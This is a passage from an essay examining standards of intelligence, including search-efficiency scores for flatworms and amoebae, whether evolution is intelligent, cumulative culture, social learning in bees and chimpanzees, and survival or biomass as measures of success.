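| 20 | 2,700 | 44 |
| 10 | 132 | 8.0 |

If changing one gene were enough, the stem cells could try all 2,700 in a single 30-hour cycle, and the worm would do worse than chance. This result understates the worm's efficiency, because the model counts the weeks the worm spent growing a head but doesn't add that time to the blind search. If the worm had to change 20 genes, it would score 44. If a million combinations of ten genes worked instead of one, the original score would fall by 6.

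The worm's own speed hardly matters. Had it taken a year to grow its new head, it would still have scored about 20.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also raise doubts about whether each worm searches at all. Ten of their 12 barium-treated worms had one pattern of gene activity and the other two had another. They conclude that the worms were not each finding one of many possible solutions. There may be only one or two solutions, or the worms, which were clones, may share an inherited response that leads them to the same one. Some worms also died. A proper average would include those failures, but Chis-Ciure and Levin use only the time that successful worms took.

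### A larger space or a better searcher?

The flatworm scores 21 and the amoeba about 2, but most of the difference comes from the number of gene combinations in the model, so it does not show that the flatworm is more intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that the score adjusts for difficulty, because a larger search space demands more effort from the organism as well as from the blind searcher. But the effort need not grow at the same rate for both. If the distance is ten times greater, the amoeba's directed trip takes ten times as long, while the blind search takes 100 times as long. The same amoeba would therefore score about one point more over 1,000 micrometres than over 100.

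Beating chance can also be very easy. A program a few lines long can look up a name in an alphabetical list by checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. It finds any of a million names in about 20 steps, while picking names at random would take a million tries on average. Its score is 4.7, well above the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the objection that organisms obviously do better than chance. They reply that their measure turns this vague truth into a number that researchers can compare between species, test statistically and prove wrong. Because scores can be added together, researchers can also work out which parts of an organism contribute most to its efficiency. Comparing organisms with chance also avoids assuming from the start that humans, or any other species, set the standard.

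These are good reasons to calculate the score, but random search is a neutral baseline only once researchers have decided what the random searcher can do. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that this is difficult. For a small circuit in the brain, they ask whether the searcher should vary the strengths of the connections, the firing rates of the neurons or whole sequences of signals. Each choice shifts the score by a constant. They consider it a strength of the measure that researchers have to state such choices openly.

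Stating the constants openly does help, since a critic can replace 2,700 with 132 and see how the score changes. The constants also cancel out when two organisms face the same problem in the same space, though not when an amoeba crossing a dish is compared with a worm adjusting its genes. The score could therefore fairly compare normal worms with worms on a drug that disrupts regeneration.

Even the advantage of having information depends heavily on the problem. In one mathematical model in *Optimal Search Strategies under Finite Resource Constraints* (2026), searchers that used information and blind searchers became equally efficient once they had plenty of resources. In another, the informed searcher's time fell exponentially as its resources grew, and the blind searcher did much worse. An organism could therefore get a high score simply because it faced a problem in which information helps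 a lot.

Levin has also worked on a way to compare organisms without a single score. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places natural and artificial systems along several dimensions according to how they are organised and how they handle information. This does not produce a single ranking, but it avoids having to treat a chemical trail and a set of genes as the same kind of problem.

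### Where the goals come from

The score also depends on what goal the organism is assumed to have. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe their amoeba as heading for food. In nature, however, starving *Dictyostelium* cells release cyclic AMP and follow it to one another. Thousands gather and build a stalk with spores on top, and roughly a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk. The calculation is the same whether an amoeba is moving toward food or toward its death. A cell that ends up in the stalk has succeeded if its goal was to reach the source of the cyclic AMP, but failed if its goal was to survive.

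Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that observers define problem spaces, and that different observers can usefully describe the same events in different ways. But they think some descriptions are better than others, because experiments can show which goals help to predict what a system will do. For example, researchers can alter the electrical pattern across a flatworm's body while it still has one normal head. If they later cut the worm, it grows two heads, and its pieces keep doing so after further cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin infer that the pattern stores a target shape, which the cells use only after an injury.

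This is much better evidence of a goal than the fact that worms usually end up with one head. It also shows that a tissue's goal can differ from what is good for the animal. A two-headed worm has matched its stored pattern but is probably no more likely to survive or reproduce.

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the evaluation in living things is often a proxy for fitness. It may measure how well the body keeps its internal conditions steady, how closely it has grown to the right shape, or how successfully it reproduces. Survival is therefore a source of goals, but not the measure of intelligence. A horseshoe crab would get some credit for finding a mate with less effort than a crab wandering at random, but none for the age of its lineage.

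The formula itself works with any goal, so the couple who use contraception could score well for avoiding pregnancy.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition is stricter than their formula. It requires an organism to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles, which is close to William James's test of Romeo and the wall. Barium is a reasonable example, since flatworms have probably not encountered much of it before. But the amoeba in their model faces no obstacle, so its score shows that it follows a chemical efficiently, but not that it could find another route if the first were blocked.

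### Is evolution intelligent?

If a solver does not need a brain, it may not need a body either. Arjonilla and Kobayashi claim that Darwinian evolution is itself intelligent. *Is There a Role for Intelligence in Evolution?* (Big Questions Online, 2016) explains that biologists tend to resist such language because they have long been sceptical of giving intelligent agents a guiding role in evolution, and because the word "intelligent" reminds them of Intelligent Design, a pseudoscientific movement.

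Evolution can search without a designer. *Search Without a Searcher* argues that a search needs a set of alternatives, rules for what to examine next and a way of evaluating the results, but not curiosity or intention. Mutation supplies alternatives, and differences in how many offspring organisms leave determine which alternatives the next generation starts from. The essay treats creatures that search deliberately as a late product of this process, not its cause.

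A well-known 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins shows how high selection could score. It started with 28 random characters and had to reach a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". In each generation it made copies with occasional errors and kept the copy closest to the line. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length, and the program reached the line in 43 generations. If it made 100 copies each time, it tried 4,300 strings and would score about 36, far higher than the flatworm.

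But Dawkins had typed in the target, and he warned that evolution has no such distant goal. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in present conditions. Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, so sight was not a goal of selection. If we choose the eye as the goal only after eyes have evolved, evolution will look like a very efficient search because we picked the goal to match the result.

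A biologist could measure how much faster a population becomes fitter under selection than through random changes alone, but this would not show that fitness is evolution's goal. Selection can keep favouring the better learners while their population dies out, and it does not adjust to prevent extinction. Evolution also has no known stored target, equivalent to the flatworm's electrical pattern, that researchers could alter to redirect it.

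Science 2.0 reports a different argument by Richard Watson, a researcher at the University of Southampton, that evolution learns from experience. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) compares evolution to an artificial neural network, which learns by changing the connections between its units in ways that increase its reward. Natural selection changes the connections through which genes control one another in ways that increase fitness. Suppose that an animal's ancestors often did better when all four legs became longer together. Selection may then favour gene connections that lengthen all four at once. A later mutation can then do in one step what would otherwise take several, so evolution has become better at evolving even though it has no foresight.

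This is a stronger case than the weasel program, because past selection affects how well a population adapts later. The advantage still depends on new conditions resembling old ones. Connections that lengthen all four legs would be a handicap if an animal later needed long back legs and short front ones.

A reader made a similar point in 2008 in response to a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which proposed measuring intelligence as the power to steer the future towards preferred outcomes, divided by the resources used. The reader mentioned sexual reproduction and mutation rates that change under stress as ways evolution had learned how to learn, and thought this qualified as a very alien form of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing by resources because it was unclear which of a system's inputs counted as resources and which as its intelligence.

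Another reader of the same post imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources to think like a second-grader. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, although the phone is more efficient. Evolution has produced eyes, wings and brains, but this took billions of years and involved an enormous number of deaths. People who admire evolution are usually impressed by its power, which Chis-Ciure and Levin do not measure.

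Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula gives evolution a high score as long as an observer supplies a goal. But their verbal account describes a living problem-solver's goals as its own, and evolution does not seem to have any. It therefore makes more sense to call evolution an effective search process than an intelligent one. They do not call it intelligent either, although they describe its major transitions as successive improvements in search.

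Evolution may nevertheless explain much of the efficiency found in individuals. If the flatworm inherited gene connections that already lead towards a barium-tolerant head, its ancestors did most of the searching, but the formula counts the resulting efficiency as the worm's own. Chollet's definition is meant to separate what a system started with from what it gained through practice. Researchers could test for this difference by putting worms that have lost their tolerance back into barium and seeing whether they grow tolerant heads faster the second time.

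## Accumulated culture and technology as the measure of intelligence

Cumulative culture is knowledge or technique that people learn from others and improve over generations. A person who sends an email relies on the work of earlier generations, as the flatworm in barium may, but she inherited most of it through learning. Many people see the products of cumulative culture as the obvious proof of intelligence. Only humans have writing, science and spacecraft, and nothing crows or chimpanzees make looks like an early version of any of them. On this view, human intelligence differs from that of other animals in kind, not just in degree.

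Psychologists compare cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people tend to keep a useful improvement once it has spread, and later generations build on it. Suppose a bow-maker can make a bow 10% better in a lifetime of tinkering. If every bow-maker starts from scratch, bows never get more than 10% better than the first one. But when each bow-maker starts from the best bow of the previous generation, bows are about 2.6 times as good after ten generations (1.1¹⁰), even though all the bow-makers are equally clever.

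In Scientific American's *The Information of Intelligence*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests measuring the human lead by comparing the lasting information that a species stores outside its genes with the information in its genes. Shakespeare's 37 plays, for example, contain 835,997 words that were not in his DNA and that we can still read. When Scharf wrote, people's devices produced about 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day. He does not calculate the ratio, but a human genome of 3.2 billion base pairs holds about 800 million bytes, so the 7.5 billion people then alive carried about 6 quintillion bytes of genetic information in total. Their devices produced that much data in less than two and a half days.

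Bytes are a poor measure of achievement, though, and Scharf offers his ratio only as a clue. All of Shakespeare's plays fit into about five million bytes, far less than a minute of phone video usually takes up.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that human intelligence differs in kind from that of other primates and cannot lie on the same scale. He bases this on *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry list eight events that changed how living things store and pass on information, including the origin of sexual reproduction and ending with human language. But a new way to pass on information could transform what a group achieves even if its members were only slightly cleverer than their ancestors, just as the bow-makers ended up with far better bows without being any cleverer.

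### Intelligent enough to own a radio

The strictest version of this standard comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Radio telescopes cannot detect a species' literature, so astronomers have often used a working definition under which a species is intelligent if it can send or receive radio signals across space.

Dolphins are not intelligent by this test, although the scientists at a 1961 meeting that helped to found the field called themselves the Order of the Dolphin. One of them, John Lilly, had impressed the others with his work on dolphin communication. The test also excludes every human before about 1900, including Shakespeare, Newton and Darwin. Guglielmo Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, so *Homo sapiens* would have failed for all but the last 125 or so of its 300,000 years. It would then have become intelligent without any change in the human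 brain.

The astronomer Frank Drake treated intelligence and technology separately. The equation he presented at a 1961 meeting estimates how many civilisations we might detect. One factor is the share of inhabited planets on which intelligent life appears, and another is the share of those on which it develops detectable technology. Radio is a sensible guide to what astronomers can find, but that does not make it a good definition of intelligence.

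Miles separates technology from individual intelligence. He expects that aliens could have far better technology than ours but would be no cleverer than we are, because he thinks natural selection stops favouring cleverer individuals once culture holds large groups together. He is speculating from a single example, but if he is right, we could infer very little about how clever individual aliens are from their technology.

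In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that the problem is more basic. In their view, "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped our ancestors thrive, and we now judge other species by that model of human success. This criticism fits the radio test well, but a label that began with human needs may still be useful for other species. For example, gardeners invented the word "weed" for their own purposes, but they can still apply it to plants in a country they have never visited.

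### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

A defender of the standard might say that only very clever individuals could have invented radios, or even bows. The psychologists Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides have made a similar argument. They think people can reason about causes well enough to design tools, traps and poisons wherever they live, and that learning from others saves them from working everything out again. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes, but they argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult place.

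Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who spent the winter on sea ice at average temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. They made parkas from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. Their snow houses could reach 10 to 20 °C inside, and they burned seal fat in soapstone lamps for heat and light. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. These materials break easily when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches most. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a bit of down over its breathing hole and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

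In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the North-West Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived for almost a thousand years. The sailors had about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. The Netsilik taught him to sew clothes from skins, drive dogs and catch seals, and he later completed the passage.

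Boyd and colleagues call such cases natural experiments, but this comparison was not quite fair because the groups differed in size. About 105 men left Franklin's ships in 1848, whereas the Central Inuit lived in small groups and Amundsen had only six companions. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed as many people as Franklin's party in one place.

The story of Burke and Wills avoids this problem, because only three men had to find food. Boyd and colleagues mention it in passing, but Henrich and McElreath (2003) tell it in detail in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. In 1860 Robert Burke led an expedition to cross Australia from south to north. He left his base camp at Cooper's Creek with Wills, King and Gray, several camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They reached the north coast after eight weeks, but Gray died on the way back, and the other three reached the camp shortly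 after their support party had left. They tried and failed to trap birds and rats. They could not catch the fish in the creek beside them, though local people often gave them some.

The three men had also seen local people make bread from nardoo, a water fern, so they made some too. They did not know that nardoo is poisonous unless it is prepared properly. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. The Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal people, rescued King, who recovered and lived with them for several months until a search party found him.

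The men's failure to work out how to treat nardoo shows how little their intelligence helped them without local knowledge. They were already exhausted, so we can't rule out that healthy people with years to spare would have worked it out. We also can't infer from the failure who was cleverer, since a Yantruwanta man left alone on King William Island would probably have died as quickly as Franklin's sailors.

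Stronger evidence comes from a people who lost part of their technology. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed the older people who knew how to make things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group lived without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. They remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. If technology measured individual intelligence, the Polar Inuit would have become much less intelligent in the 1820s and recovered in 1862.

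Individual cleverness still contributes to culture. When Greenland hunters tried to shoot from their kayaks, the boats veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters copied it badly and were so embarrassed by their crude plates that they hid them below the waterline, where the plates worked.

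Boyd and colleagues tell this story to show that improvements can come from accidents. But Reimer noticed a problem, tried one solution and then borrowed another from European ships, which is ordinary problem-solving. How much cumulative culture depends on such reasoning is still an open question, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### Toddlers against apes

Adults have had decades to absorb their culture, so comparing them with apes cannot separate what people are born with from what they have learned. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) therefore tested 105 German children aged two and a half, along with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans at African and Indonesian sanctuaries. Ten of the 16 tasks tested physical skills, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or reaching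 food with a stick. The other six tested social skills, such as copying someone's solution or working out what a person was trying to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans got 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and adding up amounts, while the children were better at three tasks that required judging causes before acting. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right, and the two ape species got 33–36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children start with special skills for learning from other people and use those skills to acquire most other distinctively human abilities.

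In 2008 the primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the social tasks were unfair. The children were tested by a member of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes had to read the gestures of a human on the other side of a barrier. This problem, which also arises when chimpanzees are asked to beg from people, may well have exaggerated the gap. It hardly affects the physical tasks, however, and on those the children surprisingly had no overall lead.

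The human lead in physical reasoning that develops after the age of two and a half probably comes partly from growing up and partly from what other people teach. A toddler's brain has years of growth ahead of it, while the average chimpanzee in the study was ten years old. The experiment therefore doesn't show that culture alone explains the later lead, and nobody could ethically raise a child without culture to find out how much each factor contributes.

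### What bees and chimpanzees learn from one another

Animals also pass on what they have learned, sometimes with changes. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques in her group were dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste. In one experiment, pairs of homing pigeons made the same journey repeatedly while experimenters kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. These pairs found efficient routes faster than single birds or pairs that stayed together.

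Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, conclude that we can no longer claim cumulative culture is uniquely human. Sceptics answer that a single pigeon could have found the same route alone. They want to see animals learn from others something no individual could invent in a lifetime. In their view, apes stay within a "zone of latent solutions", the behaviours an individual can reinvent without copying how others do them.

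Whether animals can learn from each other what they could not invent alone is very hard to test on a species that lives for decades, but bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box of sugar water that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to temporarily put extra sugar under the blue tab. They then let 15 untrained bees forage beside these demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for pushing the blue tab.

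All five learners had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned the task. If technique made no difference, a split like this would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But Bridges and colleagues suggest that technique could matter because a bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movement and reaches the sugar straight afterwards. It could therefore learn the task without being able to imitate.

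The biologist Alex Thornton, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Not just humans*, acknowledged that the sample was small but thought the result was clear. Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. The bees without demonstrators also lost interest in the closed boxes, so the learners may have succeeded partly because they kept trying.

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result from two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. A machine gave out peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay around each machine, but no chimpanzee got peanuts this way in three months. Caretakers checked the machines occasionally for another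 eight months and found no balls inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group for eight days. Over the next two months, 14 of their companions learned to work the machine. All 14 had watched others do it at least nine times, and chimpanzees that watched more tended to learn sooner.

This experiment has weaknesses too. Thieves took the videos of hundreds of early attempts, so readers have to rely partly on the researchers' word that the chimpanzees tried hard before the training. In the second phase, the team moved the machine to the edge of the enclosure and had a person supply the peanuts, which may have made the chimpanzees more interested. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cannot tell whether the learners copied the whole sequence or only noticed that the ball and the drawer mattered. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* describes an attempt to teach four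 chimpanzees at the same sanctuary to make and use sharp stone tools. The chimpanzees did not learn, but four animals are too few to settle what the species can do.

Neither of the 2024 experiments shows culture accumulating. In both, people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal, and the experiments did not test whether later learners could improve on it. *Social learning and culture in bees*, a commentary on the bumblebee study, describes learning from others what one cannot learn alone as "arguably the first step" towards the advantages of culture. The experiments still weaken the claim that only humans can take that step.

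### Breakfast and open-endedness

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other animals have cumulative culture and look for another feature that sets human culture apart. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents affect their offspring without changing their genes. These are epigenetic inheritance, which passes on chemical changes that affect how active genes are, and parental effects, such as a mother's influence on her young through the conditions she provides.

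They find that change can accumulate in all these systems, and that several copy accurately. But in animals the accumulation eventually stops, whereas in human culture it seems able to continue indefinitely.

In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan uses the example of making breakfast to explain how human culture differs from animal culture. To feed his sons, he has to get out the pots, put in the ingredients, cook them and serve the food. Each of these is a goal within the larger goal, with its own steps to carry out in the right order. He suggests that animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, and that this limits what their cultures can become. People can keep adding steps, and can build a procedure for breakfast into one for running a hotel.

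In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) makes a related distinction between improving a technique and finding a new natural effect to exploit. Generations of hunters can improve a bow, but it will always work by storing energy in a bent limb. A gun depends on a chemical explosion, and improving bows doesn't lead to a gun. Derex thinks human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new effects to exploit.

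Open-endedness is a better candidate than accumulation for a distinctively human trait, but it is hard to observe because a finite record cannot show that a process has no limit. A visitor to Earth 100,000 years ago would have found people with brains about as large as ours and tools of stone, bone and wood. Earlier humans had made much the same kind of hand-axe for over a million years. The visitor could reasonably have concluded that human culture had also reached its limits. If those people were already as capable as we are, their technology showed very little sign of it.

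### Hands, water and the ranking of peoples

A lack of technology is weak evidence that an animal lacks intelligence, because its body and habitat can also hide what its mind could do. A creature with a human brain and a dolphin's body could not light a fire, smelt copper or hold a pen, and its descendants would probably never build a radio. Octopuses have flexible arms, but most live only a year or two, and the mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from. Bumblebee colonies in cool climates last a single year and leave only young queens, who may have learned little from experienced foragers.

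The standard's other problem is that it ranks human societies. In 1877 the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan sorted the peoples of the world into stages of savagery, barbarism and civilisation, largely by their technology. The bow and arrow marked one step up, pottery the next, iron a later one, and an alphabet the last. He put the Polynesians near the bottom because they had no pottery and did not rely on the bow, although they had settled islands across thousands of miles of open ocean. Their ancestors had made pottery and given it up, so his scheme implies that the Polynesians declined during the period when they were settling the Pacific.

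Many Europeans thought such rankings reflected mental ability. According to Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science*, colonial expansion encouraged the belief that differences in mental ability explained inequality between white Europeans and other peoples. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* connects this history with research on animals. Elite white men were once the standard for human intelligence, and humans then became the standard for other beings.

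The evidence refutes the inference from tools to minds, though the standard's ugly history does not by itself refute the standard. Nineteenth-century Europeans often described the Tasmanians as the most primitive people alive because they had so few kinds of tool. Joseph Henrich later proposed that Tasmanians had lost tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a small, isolated population has fewer experts to copy. Researchers still argue about how much they lost and why. But if population size explains even part of the loss, a short list of tools partly reflects how many people were sharing ideas and can't show how clever each of them was.

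A defender of the standard can measure the capacity for open-ended culture instead of its products. Every human population would then rank equally, because a child born in any society can grow up in any other and learn what people there know. This would include populations of 100,000 years ago if they had the same capacity. Humans would still differ from horseshoe crabs in this capacity. The best argument for taking culture into account is that this difference is real, and a survival standard reflects it only through its effect on how long each lineage lasts.

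But we can no longer measure the capacity by listing inventions. To test whether a crow or a dolphin has some of it, an experimenter would have to find out whether individuals can learn a technique from others, put goals inside other goals and combine old methods in new ways. Those are tests of learning and problem-solving. If intelligence meant the achievement instead, it would belong to a society and its history, and "cumulative culture" is already a good name for that.

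### How culture helps people survive

Culture and survival overlap because much of the culture people have accumulated keeps them alive. By 5,000 years ago, humans had spread from Africa to almost every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands, with only a small contribution from local genetic change. The Polar Inuit population shrank during the decades when it lacked kayaks and bows, and grew after newcomers brought them back. The newcomers may have helped in other ways, but being able to hunt caribou again very likely contributed to the growth.

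Learning from others does not necessarily help a population. Suppose that finding the right food earns 10 points and working it out for yourself uses up 3, which leaves 7. A person who copies loses no points and gets 10 if the person she copies is right, or 0 if the information is out of date. While copiers are rare, they do better than everyone else, so copying spreads. But as more people copy, they copy one another more often, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then average 7 as well, and the population does no better than it did before anyone copied.

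The anthropologist Alan Rogers proved a result of this kind in 1988. Henrich and McElreath describe two ways to avoid this result. People may work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, or they may build on what they copy until they have techniques that nobody could have worked out alone. They expect larger gains from the second. On their account, culture was so useful to our ancestors mainly because it accumulated, and simple copying would have helped them much less.

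People can benefit from accumulated culture without understanding it. In Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures that can contain toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the same taboos but explain them quite differently. They learn the taboos mostly from prestigious women, and the taboos reduce poisoning whatever the women believe. Judged by survival alone, this behaviour would be highly intelligent, yet an outsider would learn little about toxins from the women's explanations.

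The same readiness to copy also spreads customs that do nothing for survival, and some that harm it. Boyd and colleagues mention people who risk their lives to climb icy peaks and people who seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion. The accumulated knowledge behind nuclear weapons may shorten our species' existence. A group can also accumulate knowledge without leaving descendants. A monastery, for example, may preserve and enlarge its library for a thousand years while none of its monks has children.

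## Whether a survival standard is itself human-centred

Critics can call a survival standard of intelligence human-centred, just as its supporters can dismiss the monks' library as something humans would naturally admire. People chose survival as the measure, and calling it "success" may credit bacteria, or whole species, with an aim they don't have. "Intelligent" is also a compliment, which people tend to give to whatever impresses them.

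### Other neutral measures

Persistence is one of several measures that can be applied to a group whether or not its members have brains. Biologists can also weigh a group, count its species or map where it lives. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each kind of living thing contains. The table lists these estimates alongside other measures.

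| Group | Age | Carbon in living members | Living species | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Over 3 billion years | 70 billion tonnes | Unknown | Almost everywhere, including deep below the sea floor |
| Insects | About 400 million years | Up to about 0.2 billion tonnes | About 1 million described | Every continent |
| Horseshoe crabs | About 445 million years | Tiny | 4 | Coasts of eastern North America and Asia |
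| Humans | About 300,000 years | 0.06 billion tonnes | 1 | Every continent |

Horseshoe crabs are slightly older than insects, but insects are far ahead on every other measure. Plants, at 450 billion tonnes, outweigh everything in the table combined. Bar-On and colleagues put the chance that plants rank first by mass at about 90%, because the estimate for bacteria could be ten times too high or too low.

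The ranking also depends on what we count as living matter. About 70% of plant matter is stems and trunks, which are mostly wood and do very little. About 90% of bacterial matter is deep underground, in cells that can take thousands of years to renew themselves. Without the wood and the deep cells, plants fall to about 150 billion tonnes and bacteria to about 9 billion, which puts bacteria below fungi, at 12 billion.

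Klotz concludes that, by weight, general intelligence is one of the least successful strategies in the history of life, but he compares one species with whole kingdoms. Land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) contain 200 million tonnes of carbon. Divided among the million described species of insect, that is at most 200 tonnes per species on average. Humans contain 60 million tonnes, 300,000 times as much. Few other animal species come close; Antarctic krill, at about 50 million tonnes, are an exception. Humans also outweigh all the world's wild birds by 30 to one.

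We could even multiply weight by distance travelled. The figures in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* imply a total of about 4 trillion tonne-kilometres a year for humans. Bacteria and similar cells weigh far more than we do in total, but they move so slowly that their figure is well under 50 billion. Like persistence, this measure does not take brains into account, yet humans score at least 80 times higher on it than bacteria.

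None of this makes persistence human-centred. People choose every measure, including those in physics, and finding out how long a lineage has lasted requires no human examples, tests or products. But neutrality can't justify choosing persistence over weight, which is just as neutral. A defender of the survival standard has to explain what she wants to know. Someone worried about extinction has good reason to look at persistence and range, and someone studying the carbon cycle needs weights, but neither is asking about intelligence.

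She might also have chosen persistence because it puts humans near the bottom. Murphy, who calls nearly every living being a genius, said he wanted to demote the cerebral kind of knowing. A standard chosen to rank humans low still takes them as its reference point. If *Homo sapiens* were the oldest species on Earth, a critic who wanted to humble us would have to pick a different standard.

### Does a species try to last?

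"Success" usually means getting what one was after. In *The Manifold Challenges to Understanding Human Success*, Desmond and Ramsey (2023) point out that the word can also suggest a life that fulfils its purpose, or power over others. They quote the biologist E. O. Wilson, who called "success" and "dominance" risky words in biology but thought that some organisms really were successful. One of Desmond and Ramsey's examples is *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that spread over a vast territory and lasted about two million years, longer than our own species has so far. It is hard to say, though, what *Homo erectus* was trying to do.

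Having a goal is different from tending towards an outcome. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, and gravity explains this completely. Human body temperature also returns to about 37 °C after a disturbance, but nerve cells detect the change and set off sweating or shivering to reverse it. The target temperature rises during a fever, so a person at 38 °C may shiver and reach for a blanket although she is already hotter than usual.

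A system has a goal, in this modest sense, if it detects a departure from some state and acts to correct it, whether or not it wants anything. Even individual bacteria do this. In salty water, they start to lose water through their membranes, and many kinds respond by building up substances inside the cell that draw the water back. A horseshoe crab flipped over by a wave uses its tail to right itself. When biologists say that the crab succeeded, they aren't attributing human ambitions to it.

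Species don't regulate themselves in this way. After a population falls, each survivor may have more food and raise more young, so the numbers may recover. But no crab keeps track of the population's size, and the recovery is more like the marble rolling back than like a fever. Some species breed less well as they become rarer because the survivors struggle to find mates, and the species has no mechanism for detecting and correcting this.

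Trewavas blurs the difference when he describes plants that pass on the effects of stress as behaving proactively "on behalf of the species". Suppose a plant's seedlings cope better with drought because their parent went through one. That plant will leave more descendants than its neighbours, which is enough for natural selection to favour the trait, even if the neighbours belong to the same species and die out as a result.

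Evolution may still have a direction, though most biologists and philosophers think that natural selection gives no reason to expect progress. The philosopher Hugh Desmond disagrees in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, arguing that selection in varied environments leads life to exploit a widening range of them. If he is right, life as a whole tends to spread in this way without aiming to, as gas spreads through a room.

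A defender of the survival standard can avoid the objection by saying only that horseshoe crabs have lasted 445 million years, not that they have succeeded. But then she loses much of her argument. Defining intelligence as whatever brings success sounds plausible because we think of intelligent people as good at getting what they are after. The definition loses that appeal if "success" is replaced with the lasting of a lineage, since no crab was ever trying to make its lineage last. The objection is much weaker against standards based on what individuals do, because individual organisms do have goals.

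### A compliment that people pay

The psychologist Richard Byrne argues that when we compare the intelligence of species, we borrow the word's meaning from its everyday use for people (*The Primate Origins of Human Intelligence*, in Sternberg and Kaufman's edited collection *The Evolution of Intelligence*, 2002). He opens with a joke from a 1926 guide to English usage, that intelligence is what most of us flatter ourselves we can find in the mirror. In his view, the abilities that lead us to call a species intelligent are almost always human ones, and we wouldn't recognise any other sort of intelligence. Byrne (2018) describes intelligence as a package of useful skills that strike people as "smart".

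Calling bacteria "intelligent" doesn't make the word less human-centred if it is still meant as a compliment. People who call bacteria the most intelligent organisms usually mean to praise them, and the praise depends on an audience that already regards intelligence as the best thing a creature can have. Critics of human-centred standards wanted to change that attitude.

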